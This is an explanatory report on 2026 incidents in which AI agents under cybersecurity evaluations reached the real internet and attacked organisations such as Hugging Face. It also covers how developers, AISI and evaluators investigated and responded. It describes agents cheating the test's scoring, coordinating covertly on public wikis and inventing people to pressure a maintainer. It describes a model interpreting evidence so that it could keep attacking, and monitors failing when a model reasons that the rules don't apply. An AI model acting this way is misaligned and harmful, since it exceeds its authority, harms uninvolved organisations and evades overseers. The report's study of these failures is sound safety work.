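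The agents were taking ExploitGym, a difficult test in which a model must break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. Some looked for answers elsewhere, including at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. They got into its systems on 11 July and spread further the next day. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and its staff linked it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged that its models were responsible.

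OpenAI asked the evaluator METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of their findings, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a way of cheating that worked across the whole test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. The agents had read that the program checked how a model found its answer, but OpenAI's version didn't, so this effort was pointless.

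Most of these agents were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198.

OpenAI had also run the test without most of the protections on the models its customers use. It later built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure, and found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and controls could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100.

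### Four developers with the same contractor

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests and began searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the announcement as the reason for the search, which makes this the best-documented case of one AI developer learning from another's accident. By the next day, Anthropic had found three cases, among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

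All three cases happened in tests built by Irregular, a security company that works for several AI developers. Claude had to find information hidden in a fictional network. It was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one case, the fictional company shared its name with a real web address, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. In the third, an experimental model broke into an unrelated company and stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

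Anthropic told Irregular about its own incident on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website whose address matched a fictional target, according to OpenAI (2026). The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported that Google learned at the end of July that Gemini had hacked the companies in May, during a test that Irregular had also run. Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August and promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026). In The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Irregular described Meta's case as the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed. The dates suggest that Anthropic's warning led Irregular to check its other clients' tests, although OpenAI's account doesn't give Irregular's reason.

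Four rivals therefore had much the same accident through the same contractor, Irregular. Irregular was better placed than any of its clients to notice the common cause, because it worked with all of them.

Anthropic's first search had also missed some records. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. That search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. If someone had caught the January case at the time, Irregular might have corrected its set-up before the attacks that began in April.

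### Two companies' models in the same British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its own accident on 28 July, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system on which it was testing seven models' hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their developers' filters to measure the most the models could do. It stopped the tests within about an hour.

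Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. One of its agents tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI had given several companies' models the same tasks and knew how many attempts each had made. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action on the live internet in 9 of 43 runs, compared with 1 of 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models were equally likely to do this and every run was independent, a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time.

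But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents and accounts they could reuse, and later agents found them. OpenAI's model reused a login credential that another developer's agent had left behind. AISI traced most of the 19 unauthorised actions to one agent's sustained effort. One agent's actions could therefore account for several of the nine bad runs, so the comparison is much weaker evidence against Mythos 5 than 78 independent runs would be.

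AISI had also not told the agents in its instructions how they could use the internet, so they might not have known that the targets were off limits. AISI replayed the scenario to test this and described the replay in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise did not make it attack less often.

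### How long it took to find out

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer or tester recognised it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July, after preparations from May | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | September |
| OpenAI's case with Irregular | – | 29 July | 4 August |
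| AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |
| Google's three cases | May | End of July | 18 September |

Most of the delay in publishing came from the time it took to detect the accidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI generally published within about a week of recognising an accident, but Anthropic took about seven months to find its January case. AISI noticed fastest because it was monitoring its network for unusual traffic, even though it had no monitor designed for the test itself.

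Google held back for another reason. It decided that its cases did not need to be disclosed because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each time it determined that it was inside a real company's systems. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running record of such accidents, Google confirmed the cases only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the few AI laboratories that had not disclosed a lapse.

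Rivals could have used Google's information because Gemini had stopped, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real and carried on. Anthropic would have had good reason to ask what Google did differently in training, or whether Google's test had made the mistake easier to spot.

Outsiders uncovered other cases. In early September, four researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had been using public wikis as a message board. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI had kept quiet about this for weeks. Soon after, three of the same researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, in May. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then checked whether the agents had used its sites in the same way. It found edits to its wikis, heavy traffic and some failed attempts to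 exploit a note-taking tool.

On 9 October Anthropic reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by the US government. Willison quotes a *New York Times* report that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form.

These disclosures can't be used to rank the companies, partly because Anthropic's count reflects how widely it searched.

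### What the investigators learned about the causes

OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic all came to suspect that tasks a model could not complete as intended were a cause of misbehavior. Errors in AISI's instructions sometimes led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Two of Anthropic's first three cases began when Claude had trouble reaching its fictional target. But AISI's agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. The agreement is also weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because OpenAI and Anthropic published after AISI and could have read its report.

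Anthropic tested a related explanation, that models learn this behaviour when training rewards them for cheating. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments where it could cheat, then put it in simulations based partly on the accidents at AISI and OpenAI. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated companies. The same model without the extra training misbehaved less, so the training very probably caused the difference. Anthropic thanked OpenAI for sharing details that helped build the simulations.

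In September, Anthropic also withdrew its July claim that its own accidents were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. It had based that claim on Claude's written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Before the withdrawal, researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with stronger evidence that the targets were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but generally kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

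Anthropic found that one of its new reasoning monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. OpenAI calculated that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved that monitor with hindsight, and some of its agents had openly written that they were probably exceeding their authority. A monitor that works well when a model admits to breaking a rule may work badly when the model argues that the rule doesn't apply.

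Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its four accidents, whereas OpenAI's agents had worked as a group. But those four don't include AISI's test, in which an agent did try to recruit others. Claude's good record on coordination may therefore be partly due to how Irregular's tests kept agents apart.

### What the companies changed

After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a sealed test environment, Anthropic said the disclosure made clear that it should strengthen its own test environments. Anthropic's own accident had not taught it this, because Claude had reached the internet through a connection left open by mistake. Anthropic has since moved its riskiest cybersecurity tests to stronger environments.

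It also turned off internet access by default for cybersecurity tests, including those run by outside partners. Testers must state what a model may attack, check that the task has a solution and monitor the test as it runs. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling a model that it has no access, which may be false. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

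OpenAI paused some training in August while it secured its systems. It now requires monitors to read the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

These first measures were not enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a second pause in the training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model again gained limited internet access. OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

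Both companies therefore ended up with similar rules, but each had enough accidents of its own to explain them, so the similarity is not evidence that one copied the other. A drawback of the rules is that a model tested without internet access may look less dangerous than it is, since real attackers use the internet. AISI plans to allow access only when its staff can justify it, and to control what a model can reach.

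### The companies' private channel

AI developers already had a private way to warn one another. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share safety information. As of May 2026 there were six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

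- Vulnerabilities, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards
- Threats, such as a group trying to gain unauthorised access to a model
- Capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help make weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests whose purpose could be harmless or dangerous. In May it added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms but did not describe any, so outsiders can't judge how much the agreement achieves.

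None of the three categories mentions accidents in a company's own training or testing. A member could probably report the Hugging Face break-in as a capability of concern, since it involved autonomy and a cyberattack. The fault in Irregular's tests fits less easily, because it lay in the test setup, not in a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends voluntary sharing for near misses and warns that broad reporting duties could make the important cases harder to find.

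The agreement also leaves out many of the organisations that had information to share or lessons to learn. In May, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Moonshot AI were not members of the Forum, although it planned to try sharing information with other frontier developers. Irregular, Hugging Face and AISI were also outside it, and in July each had information the developers needed. Anthropic credited OpenAI's public announcement with prompting its own search, and developers outside the Forum could read that announcement just as easily.

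### What the law makes companies report

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | Closely modelled on California's | Serious harm to people, rights, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
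| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Do rivals see the report? | No, but the state will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | No, but the new office will publish annual reports | No |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Signing the EU's Code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents.

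Most of the 2026 accidents fit California's definition poorly. Nobody died or was physically injured, and the damage fell far short of the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring it out. One could argue that OpenAI's agents met the second condition, since OpenAI was testing whether they could hack, not whether they would escape, but a company's lawyers could argue the opposite.

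The EU's Code has a more suitable trigger, because its category for cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks even if no one is hurt. It is less clear whether the Code covers models that a company never sells. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for models that the AI Act covers, depends on legal thresholds for computing power. An internal research model led the attack on Hugging Face, although GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part.

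Even a prompt report to one of these authorities would not have warned Anthropic to check its tests, because the report would have gone to a government office that could have kept it confidential. American nuclear operators, by contrast, report failures to INPO, which passes the lessons on to every other operator. An AI authority could similarly publish an anonymised warning, such as "check whether your sealed tests can reach the internet". It would need to do so quickly, because an annual summary would arrive too late to stop the same accident at the next company.

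### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could carry lessons between companies if they have enough access and are free to publish. For METR's first investigation at OpenAI, the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to a copy of their report on beSpacific (2026). They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

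The dates the report covered mattered more than its redactions. OpenAI's staff had missed the warnings in May and June, so the agreed period included the agents' behaviour but left out the company's worst mistakes. A commenter on a forum copy of the report objected to these terms and asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has, since air accident investigators don't let airlines choose the period they study.

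Anthropic agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of its four cases. METR would have eight weeks, with an option to extend, and could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with METR.

Both companies have since given evaluators a longer-term role. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

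OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay does little harm to a study of a model's long-term tendencies, but it could do a lot of harm if the evaluator has found a fault that other companies have too.

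METR now works inside both companies, which could help it, like Irregular, notice a weakness they share. The value of this to the companies depends on whether METR may tell one about an unpublished problem at the other. Unlike bank examiners, these evaluators work by invitation, so a company that dislikes their findings could decline to renew the arrangement.

### Reasons for keeping accidents secret

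Publishing a detailed account of a break-in immediately could help someone repeat it and expose the victims to more attacks. This gives companies a good reason to withhold the methods for a while, but not to conceal that an accident happened. OpenAI told the maker of the faulty software about the flaw and described the incident publicly in general terms. Anthropic released the transcript of one case and withheld others to protect the organisations that Claude had attacked.

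Trade secrets are also a concern, because a full account of an accident may reveal how a company trains its models. But the most useful lessons of 2026 contained few such secrets. Any developer could check whether a test was connected to the internet, or whether its tasks could be solved, without knowing how Claude was trained. Where the details are sensitive, an evaluator can read them and publish only the conclusion.

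Competition law makes companies cautious about sharing safety information privately. If rivals meet to discuss safety and then all delay their models, a regulator may suspect them of colluding. The Forum has tried to reduce this risk by letting members use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. Publishing an account of an accident should carry even less risk, because the company is not making a private arrangement with anyone.

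Liability is harder to deal with. A frank report gives victims' lawyers evidence, and a company that discloses first also attracts the first criticism. Meta disclosed its accident on 5 August, and two days later US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to its chief executive to question its safeguards and governance. Google stayed silent and avoided similar public questions for another six weeks.

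A company can't count on keeping an accident secret when its agents leave traces on other people's computers, so silence became less attractive once outsiders started looking. Researchers found OpenAI's messages on public wikis, and a newspaper learned of Google's cases. Both companies then had to explain why they had said nothing, as well as what their models had done.

METR has proposed that companies log all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Companies would probably record more incidents if the law gave them some protection when they reported promptly and honestly, as US aviation rules do for pilots who report their own unintentional violations. That protection should not cover a company that sees its agents reach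 the internet in May and lets the tests continue into July.
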